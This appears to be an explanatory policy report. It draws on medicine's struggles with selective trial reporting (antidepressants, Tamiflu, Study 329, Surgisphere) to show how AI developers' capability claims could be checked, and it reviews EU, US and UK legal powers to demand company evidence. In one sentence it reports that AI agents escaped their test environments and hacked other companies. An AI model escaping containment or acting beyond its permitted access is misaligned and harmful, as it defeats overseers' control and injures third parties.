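In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal papers reporting those trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in papers that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every paper would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), whereas the FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%).

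Missing trials and misleading papers contributed about equally to the inflated success rate. If the 51 published trials had appeared with accurate conclusions, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misdescribing some of the published trials raised it to 94%. A complete list of trials would have exposed the missing ones, but readers would have needed the planned outcomes and the results to spot the misleading papers.

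Selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective. The usual measure of effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The journal figure was 32% higher overall and 11% to 69% higher for individual drugs. Psychiatric News noted that every drug still beat placebo on the full data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

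Antidepressants may be an extreme case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to 24 trials, 4 of which were unpublished. The effect size in the published trials was only slightly higher than in the FDA data, and the difference could have been due to chance. The 32% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much selective reporting inflates claims in other fields, including AI.

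Reporting has since improved. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the inflation in effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

Some of the remaining problems were subtle. For one drug, a company combined two negative trials in a single paper and changed its planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, but when Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses, the effect was not significant (P = 0.27). The company's paper reported the separate negative results, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

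Disputes over drug trial results continue. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, described a trial of a recent antidepressant that a leading journal had published as clearly positive. Public records make such checks possible, but someone has to put in the time, and Kennedy spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to make his case.

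### Tamiflu

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the antiviral drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). Its health department said the drug would save lives and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, such official claims to a single 2003 analysis. That analysis pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, but journals had published only two of them in full.

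The FDA knew about the same ten trials and concluded that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications. It made Roche state this on the drug's label, but never challenged the other US health agencies that were making much stronger claims. A regulator with private access to the evidence may therefore do little to correct public claims that go beyond it.

Doshi and colleagues belonged to a team at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. When the team asked Roche for the data in October 2009, the company replied that another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have kept all the data confidential and barred the reviewers from disclosing that the contract existed. The team refused to sign. That December, Roche publicly promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

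The reviewers wanted clinical study reports, the full trial accounts that companies prepare for regulators. These run to hundreds or thousands of pages and include the plans for the trial and its analysis, along with detailed tables of results. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, study reports gave German assessors complete information on 90% of the items they needed, compared with 51% for registry entries and 46% for journal papers.

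Outsiders who don't know what a complete record looks like can easily accept a partial one. Roche sent the reviewers about 3,200 pages, which were only parts of the reports. The reviewers didn't realize this immediately, and Roche later cited their apparent satisfaction as a reason not to send more. It also cited patient confidentiality, intellectual property, the reviewers' contact with journalists and doubts about their independence. In April 2011 it told them they already had all the detail they needed. Some of Roche's requests were reasonable, such as asking to see the team's analysis plan, which the reviewers had supplied.

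The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, gave the reviewers tens of thousands more pages in 2011. But the agency lacked the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. Roche supplied its reports in 2013.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the resulting review, drew on 107 clinical study reports about Tamiflu and a similar drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions (a difference of 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9). It caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults treated with it.

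Tamiflu's effect on pneumonia depended on how the trials had recorded it. The drug seemed to prevent about one case for every 100 people treated, but patients had reported these cases and nobody had verified them. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials couldn't settle whether the drug reduced complications because none had defined pneumonia, a problem that more data would not have fixed. AI developers' success rates can have the same weakness if nobody defined success before the work began.

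Some researchers still disagree with the review's approach. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* objects that it counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. A later analysis, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about a day in patients with confirmed flu but not in the others. The Cochrane group had acknowledged that results from seasonal flu might not apply to a pandemic. Access to the reports let both sides argue about methods and patients instead of about what Roche was withholding.

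### Study 329

Study 329 tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, on adolescents with depression. The company now called GSK ran the trial in the 1990s, randomly assigning 275 patients to paroxetine, placebo or an older antidepressant. A 2001 journal paper concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), an outside team's reanalysis of the trial using the company's records, concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for adolescents with depression.

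The original protocol named two main outcomes and six secondary ones. One main outcome was the change in patients' scores on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52. Scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as meaningful, and it was not statistically significant. None of the other planned outcomes showed a significant benefit.

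The paper could report a benefit because it included four outcomes that weren't in the protocol, and these were the only ones it reported as significant. The company's study report compared the drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes. If 28 outcomes were independent and a drug had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

The real chance was lower because the outcomes were related, but it was still well above 5%. According to the study report, the company added the four outcomes to an analysis plan about two months before it found out which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

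Their analyses of the planned outcomes matched the company's report exactly. The records of whether patients improved were sound, and the misleading conclusion came from the choice of outcomes. An audit that only compared the paper's figures with those records could have missed the problem, so auditors of AI claims also need the original plan.

The safety records were less reliable. The company coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a vague term that hid what had happened. Its staff also failed to copy some events from patients' forms into the summary tables, and the paper left out types of events that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The table compares the three accounts.

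| | Journal paper (2001) | Company's study report | Reanalysis (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| All adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

Part of the increase comes from counting events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. The reanalysis also required some judgment, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that others could classify a few cases differently.

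### A closed window on 77,000 pages

GSK let the team view all 275 patients' forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, complained that they were confined to a single window, had to enter passwords repeatedly and couldn't use their own software. In practice only one person could do the work, with a colleague checking unclear cases.

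The team therefore read only 93 forms, about a third of the total, or around 26,000 pages at the average length of 280. It chose the forms of the 85 patients known to have withdrawn from the trial and eight others who had become suicidal, which was a sensible way to look for serious harm. For paroxetine, the company's tables had missed 23 of the 159 adverse events on these forms, or 14%. That error rate can't be applied to the other 182 patients because the team didn't choose the forms at random. The forms it read were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

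Critics could point out that some of the researchers weren't neutral. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one of them had been an expert witness against GSK and that a law firm had paid another to analyse documents about the trial. To limit bias, the team followed the company's own protocol, classified harms without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and published its data so that others could check its work. These are good rules for any outsider checking a company's claim, including a competitor or a committed critic.

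The 2001 paper is still in the scientific record. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents. The journal added a warning to the paper only in September 2025, after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other papers had cited it 451 times. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that a judge had dismissed the suit while the journal's review was still unfinished. GSK has said that the paper reflects its authors' honestly held views and that it doesn't consider the paper false or misleading.

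Some reviewers now use only evidence they can trace. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) included only results they could verify against a source in their review, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*. They cited the reporting problems that reanalyses had found in influential trials.

### Registration and results reporting

The US government launched its public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% in five months as the rule took effect the following year.

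A 2007 US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, made registration compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage. It works in two steps:

1. Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, the trial's sponsor must register the design and the main outcomes. The register keeps dated versions of each entry, so readers can see whether the sponsor later changed the outcomes.
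2. The sponsor must usually post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The FDA can fine those who don't more than $10,000 a day.

Sponsors have often missed the legal deadline for posting trial results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the time of the study. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

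Enforcement was even weaker. Turner and colleagues report that by 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, at $10,000 for each day a trial was late, but hadn't. Journals also applied their own rule inconsistently and continued to publish many trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

Registration probably still helped. Reporting of negative antidepressant trials improved after these changes, though lawsuits and bad publicity over the same period could explain some of the improvement.

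### Europe's publication policy

Europe went further by releasing the study reports themselves. Cochrane (2017) explains that the EMA began releasing them on request in late 2010. In October 2016 the agency began publishing them for anyone to read under Policy 0070. The policy covers only documents received since January 2015, so it leaves out most older drugs.

Under Policy 0070, the company removes patients' identities from its report and proposes any cuts it wants to make for commercial reasons. It has to justify each cut, and the agency makes the final decision. Most of the report usually remains, including the protocol and the analysis plan.

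A disclosure policy also needs staff to carry it out. The agency suspended its policy in December 2018, when Britain's departure from the European Union forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines and resumed wider publication in September 2023, starting with drugs that contained new active substances. Researchers went almost five years without routine publication, although they could still request individual reports.

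Companies also challenged the agency in court. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against two of them, PTC Therapeutics and MSD's animal health business, which had tried to stop the agency from releasing reports to people who had requested them. The court rejected their argument that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole. It held that a company has to identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain specifically how, rather than appeal generally to commercial secrecy.

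### Independent gatekeepers

Study reports contain mostly summaries and tables. To redo an analysis from the beginning, researchers need each patient's data, which are too sensitive to publish. Several organizations now act as intermediaries between companies and the researchers who request such data.

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) project is one of the most independent programmes for sharing trial data. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic gave it all the trial data on a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery. Two outside teams analysed the data separately, and both reported in 2013 that the product had little or no meaningful advantage over a traditional bone graft. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave the project full authority to decide who could use its trial data. The company therefore cannot turn away critics, but the project can share only the data it receives.

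Vivli, a nonprofit platform launched in 2018, works with many companies and universities. Researchers choose from a catalogue of trials and submit a proposal. If reviewers approve it, the researchers sign an agreement and usually analyse the data in a secure online workspace. Companies can choose how much of the approval decision to hand to independent reviewers.

Researchers have used data-sharing services for drug trials less than the services' supporters hoped. *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data* (Navar et al., 2016) found that researchers had requested data from only about one in six of the more than 3,000 trials on three early platforms. Most wanted to answer new questions, and very few planned to check the original results. Checking is slow and brings little credit, and the team that reanalysed Study 329 had no dedicated funding.

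Some trials are never listed in the catalogue. A page on another platform, *Reasons why access cannot be provided (enquiries for GSK studies)*, lists 86 instances in which GSK couldn't provide a requested study. In 29 of them no data were available, in 22 no journal had yet accepted the study, and in 21 GSK lacked the legal authority. Privacy was rarely the obstacle, since only two instances involved a risk of identifying patients and none involved the patients' consent forms.

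Journals have tried the weaker remedy of making researchers state whether they will share their data. Naudet and co-authors point out in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that such statements don't ensure sharing. They want journals to enforce sharing and check whether it happens.

### Surgisphere

Private patient databases have caused problems too. On May 22, 2020, the *Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients given the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, then a popular treatment, were more likely to die. Within days the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company whose founder was one of the study's authors. His co-authors hadn't seen the raw records.

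Outsiders noticed problems by comparing the study with public statistics. The study attributed 73 deaths to Australian hospitals by April 21, but Australia had recorded only 67 COVID-19 deaths by then. Surgisphere said it had placed a hospital in the wrong continent. More than 100 researchers wrote to the *Lancet* with this and other concerns and asked for an independent check.

The co-authors then commissioned an audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, arguing that this would breach its agreements with hospitals and their confidentiality requirements. On June 4 the co-authors retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data. That same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on the same database.

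Surgisphere refused on the grounds of its confidentiality agreements with hospitals. Such agreements are common, and many honest companies give similar reasons. The co-authors retracted because nobody independent could confirm that the records were real, and they didn't have to prove them false. An AI developer that refuses an audit, however, can leave its figure on its website, where no editor or co-author can withdraw it.

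AI developers are much less likely to have invented their logs, since their products have millions of users. Gaps and labelling errors are a more realistic danger. Comparing the logs with outside totals can catch some of these errors too, as it did with Facebook's missing users.

### Which remedies suit AI

Internal evaluations and staff experiments are the AI claims most like drug trials. They have a beginning and an end, and a developer can decide in advance what to measure. For these, the developer could prepare something like a clinical study report, containing:

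- the original plan, with the date of every change;
- the exact tasks, instructions and harness;
- the result of every run, including failed and abandoned ones;
- the cases left out, with the reasons.

A trusted outsider could read the developer's full evaluation report, while the public could read a version without the test questions. Study 329 shows why a summary isn't enough. The team that reanalysed this drug trial found the added outcomes by reading the protocol, and the miscoded harms by reading doctors' original descriptions.

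Europe's rule on redactions would also work well for AI reports. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report on its research. Under an approach like the EMA's, it would have to justify each removal to someone else, who would decide. AI developers would probably get more redactions approved than drug companies do, because patents usually stop rivals from copying a drug even when they can read its trial reports, while AI developers often rely on keeping their training methods secret. This difference is a reason to allow more redactions, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer.

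Trial registration would be harder to copy. The FDA has a nearly complete list of trials because companies must notify it before testing a new drug on people in the United States, but nobody needs permission to run an AI evaluation. Journals could also insist on registration because companies wanted to publish in them, whereas AI developers mostly publish on their own websites. A register would be most credible for large, expensive tests that a developer would struggle to run secretly.

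Drug trials are a poor model for usage data. Products collect telemetry continuously, without a trial's defined start and planned end. Users also choose when to use AI, so even complete logs lack a trial's comparison group.

AI usage data is more like ordinary health records, which hospitals collect during treatment and researchers later reuse, than like drug trial data. Medicine has made much less progress with these records than with trial data. *Transparency in the secondary use of health data*, a review of official and professional guidance, found 19 recommendations on how to report methods but only one on how to report results. It also found very little advice on sharing data or code. AI developers and their auditors would therefore have to write their own standard for usage data, starting with how to define the period, the users included and the labels.

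Gatekeepers could help with both kinds of evidence, but they would have to work differently from those for drug trial data. Removing a patient's identity from a trial form is fairly easy because the form records set items such as doses and test scores, whereas a conversation can contain anything the user typed. An AI gatekeeper would therefore do better to approve researchers to run protected queries or read a sample on the company's premises than to send them files. It would also need funding for checks, since few researchers volunteer to repeat someone else's work.

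Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. The Study 329 reanalysis came out 14 years after the original paper, but doctors could still use it because paroxetine hadn't changed. The Tamiflu reviewers took four and a half years to get from their first request to their final review. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, and by then a corrected score would mainly show how honest the developer had been. Auditors of AI claims need to agree on data access with the developer before it publishes a score.

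Medicine's most effective remedy was to make drug approval depend on disclosure. Drug companies gave the FDA their negative trials because they couldn't sell the drug otherwise, while many sponsors ignored a reporting deadline whose fines nobody collected. AI developers don't need approval to announce that a model writes 80% of their code. A large customer could create a similar incentive on a smaller scale by ignoring any capability figure in a bid unless the developer also supplied the test plan and all the results.

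## Legal powers to demand and test company data

Several public bodies can demand the evidence behind a capability figure that an AI developer has published. Most of these powers exist to prevent harm or to protect buyers and investors, so officials can't use them just out of curiosity about a figure. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Power | Who can demand what | Do outsiders see it? | Penalty for a false answer | Used on an AI capability claim? |
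|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission: documents, information and access to general-purpose models | Rarely | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known case |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers: data from very large platforms and search engines | Yes, the researchers do, and they must publish their results | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the act | No known case |
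| California's SB 53 | State officials: incident reports and risk summaries; the public gets safety documents | Partly | Up to $1 million per violation | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Partly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission: documents and testimony | Usually only if a case follows | Prosecution for knowingly false answers | Yes, Workado's accuracy claim |
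| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission: support for statements to investors | Partly | Prosecution, fines and investor lawsuits | Yes, the "AI washing" cases |
| UK parliamentary committee | Members of Parliament: papers and witnesses | If the committee publishes them | Contempt of Parliament, with little practical force | Yes, a request for METR's unredacted report |
| US congressional subpoena | Congressional committees: documents and testimony | If the committee publishes them | Prosecution for knowingly false answers | Not for METR's report |

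### Europe's power to inspect models

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

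When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the source code and appoint independent experts. It must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little beyond the outcome.

Developers can be fined for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading answers as well as wrong ones, which makes the act one of the few laws that penalize selective reporting. If the Commission asked for all ten results of an internal evaluation and a developer sent only the best three, the developer would risk a fine even if those three were accurate. The rule covers only what developers tell the Commission.

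The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people to study the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and gives the AI Office as an example of an evaluator that ran tests others had designed.

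To demand the records behind Anthropic's 80% figure, the Commission would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance with the act, which would be difficult for a share of merged code. It would have a stronger case for demanding evidence about the speed of AI research, because the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of severe risk. The Commission could therefore probably ask for some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. These powers would be harder to use on unreleased models, because the act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market.

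Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules for responsible testing and disclosure.

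Each signatory sends the AI Office a report on its model, including any available outside evaluations that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. The report must include at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which the company draws itself, and the office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to check the scoring. If a tenth of the scores were wrong, five samples would include a wrong one only 41% of the time.

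### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to company data. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure, and that their request is necessary and proportionate. The company can object and propose other data (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*), but the regulator decides.

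That is a major advantage over Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, where the company chose the groups and had the final say on what data to share. The Commission has also enforced Article 40, fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large", so chatbots aren't automatically covered. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the service's duties depend on designation. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, can fall under the act as part of that platform.

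Even then, researchers can request data only to study risks to people in the EU and the company's efforts to reduce them. A study of how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might qualify, but a check of how much code Claude writes at Anthropic would not. A version of Article 40 for AI developers would therefore need to cover internal evaluations as well as users' conversations.

### False statements under state law

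California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars larger developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

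A claim that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code would probably fall outside this rule, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The rule is more likely to cover the August risk report's "less than twofold" speedup, which bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. But METR's criticism of that figure would not be enough for a state lawyer to win, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and Anthropic could argue that its central estimate of below two made the statement reasonable.

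Under SB 53, a developer that redacts trade secrets from a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports that METR writes under private contracts, but legislators could extend it to them.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and bans on misleading statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger. Neither law sets up routine inspections of developers' logs, so officials may not discover a false statement unless an employee or outside evaluator reports it.

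### Evidence for advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an advertising claim before they make it. If a company lacked good evidence at the time, the FTC can act without having to prove that the claim is false, which makes the rule well suited to claims that rest on private data.

Workado, for example, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than guessing if half the texts came from AI. The FTC alleged that Workado had developed the tool using only academic writing. The 98% figure might have been right for essays, but Workado also sold the tool for blog posts and other content. The claim failed one of the five checks because the figure did not measure the capability named.

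Workado settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in August 2025, requires the company to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence and write to its customers about the settlement. If Workado breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. The penalty is mild, but a duty to keep the evidence would help anyone who later has to check an AI developer's figures.

A figure about a developer's own workplace is a less obvious target for the FTC, which would have to show that the figure influenced customers. That is plausible if a company uses its staff's productivity to sell a coding tool, but less so if the figure appears in a research article.

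The FTC has begun to use its investigative powers on the leading developers. Curi's *Scoop* (2026), written for Axios, reported that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on October 14, 2026. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials could bring capability claims into the investigation, although its reported focus is possible harm to consumers.

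The investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC could in principle demand METR's evidence from METR itself, even if a company refused to provide it, but developers might then give evaluators less access.

### Liability to investors

US regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said it used clients' data in its AI models when it didn't. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, when staff had to help with the vast majority of them.

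The fraud case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, involves the claim most similar to the figures AI developers publish. Prosecutors charged him in April 2025, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases automatically, while contract workers did them by hand. According to the charges, the company's true automation rate was effectively zero. An automation rate is a typical claim based on private data, and investors couldn't check it from outside the company.

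All these cases involve large gaps between the claim and the facts. A regulator would find it much harder to bring a case over whether generated code belongs in the denominator, especially if the company disclosed its choice.

A company takes on more legal risk when it includes a figure in a share offering. Under the Securities Act, it can be liable for a material error in its registration statement even if the error was innocent. If the same error appeared only in a blog post, investors would usually have to sue under a different rule and show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. An error in the 90% share of code that the press reported around Anthropic's October filing would therefore carry more legal risk in the filing than on the company's website.

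The SEC can also ask for the evidence before an offering goes ahead. Its staff send companies written questions about their filings and often ask them to support claims about products or market position. The SEC publishes the letters and replies at least 20 business days after the review ends, although companies can request confidential treatment for sensitive parts. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its letters may soon show whether SEC staff questioned its capability figures. Under SEC guidance from 2020, companies should also define the performance measures they report to investors, explain how they calculate them and disclose changes in method.

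Securities law is less effective when a company says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. So a company could legally withhold a disappointing internal test result unless another rule required disclosure. But if it called its model the best on "all our tests" while omitting that result, investors could sue.

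### Driverless cars and the missing mileage

Even when reporting is compulsory, a company may still control part of a safety calculation, as it does with driverless cars. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Lin and colleagues explain that these reports may be incomplete or unverified, don't adjust for how far the cars drove, and can include several accounts of the same crash. A company with a large fleet could report more crashes than a rival even if its cars were safer.

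Waymo supplies the missing mileage. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

so an 82% reduction means that Waymo's crash rate was 0.18 of the human rate. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the ratio would really be 0.198 and the reduction about 80%. The reduction would fall to 50% only if the cars had driven just 36% of the reported miles. An error that large would be hard to hide, because California's transport regulator also collects mileage from robotaxi companies. Those figures come from the companies too, but they create a second record that Waymo would have to falsify.

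The human crash rate is more open to dispute. US officials estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so researchers have to add these back to make a fair comparison. If the human rate behind the 82% figure includes this correction, removing it would reduce the safety gain to about 74%. Researchers also have to choose human drivers who use similar roads in similar conditions. Lin and colleagues cite a published checklist for such studies, which covers geography, road type and operating conditions.

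Outsiders can test much of this because Waymo publishes its mileage by city and a list of the crashes it counted, which researchers can match to the government's reports. They can then compare the crashes with a different human benchmark. Insurance claims provide another check, since injured people have a good reason to file them. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo employees worked on that study, so it wasn't fully independent, but the claims came from outside the company.

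Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo's cars covered.

Regulators have also punished a false crash report. In October 2023 a car operated by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its reports. Cruise later agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000.

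AI developers could similarly be required to report some data while other data stays voluntary. A law might make them report every serious incident involving an AI agent, but a total of 20 incidents would mean little without the number of sessions and what the agents were doing. Legislators should therefore require developers to report that usage data too.

### Requests for METR's full report

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's powers. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release but can't compel companies to share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,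 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification.

On November 27, nine days after the committee published that report, its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic to request METR's unredacted report or the missing material in another form. He also asked for the basis of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

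Anthropic refused on December 4. In the company's letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) says the omitted information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepts that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne had asked about each redaction, but White gives one general reason for all of them. Europe's drug regulator would not accept such a blanket explanation from a drug company.

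Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the material by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in private. This is a strong response to Anthropic's stated reason. The company could still worry about leaks, since the committee has 11 members and staff. A supervised reading room would reduce that risk, and the committee could bring technical advisers to help interpret the evidence.

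If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could formally order it to produce the report. The House of Commons can find a person in contempt for disobeying, but it last imposed a fine in 1666, and Anthropic's main offices are in the United States. Such orders work better on people in Britain. In 2018 the Commons obtained internal Facebook documents from an American software executive who was visiting London, even though a California court had sealed them.

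A US congressional committee would have more power over an American company. If it acted on Kelsey Piper's call for a subpoena, it could demand the report from Anthropic or METR, and a confidentiality agreement between the two wouldn't excuse either from complying. Because the committee could then publish the evidence, it has good reason to agree on security rules first.

Individual members of Congress can request company data but cannot compel its release. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies in August 2026 about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Both companies sent some information, but neither provided the transparency the members had requested, according to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency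 About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The members had also called for hearings.

### Independent verification organizations

Several legislatures want licensed outside bodies, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), to do the checking. An IVO would assess an AI system against set requirements, while a public authority would license the IVO and could withdraw its licence. Kalkar and colleagues describe the US laws and proposals as of October 2026:

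- California's SB 813, enacted in September, creates a state designation for IVOs but doesn't require any developer to use one.
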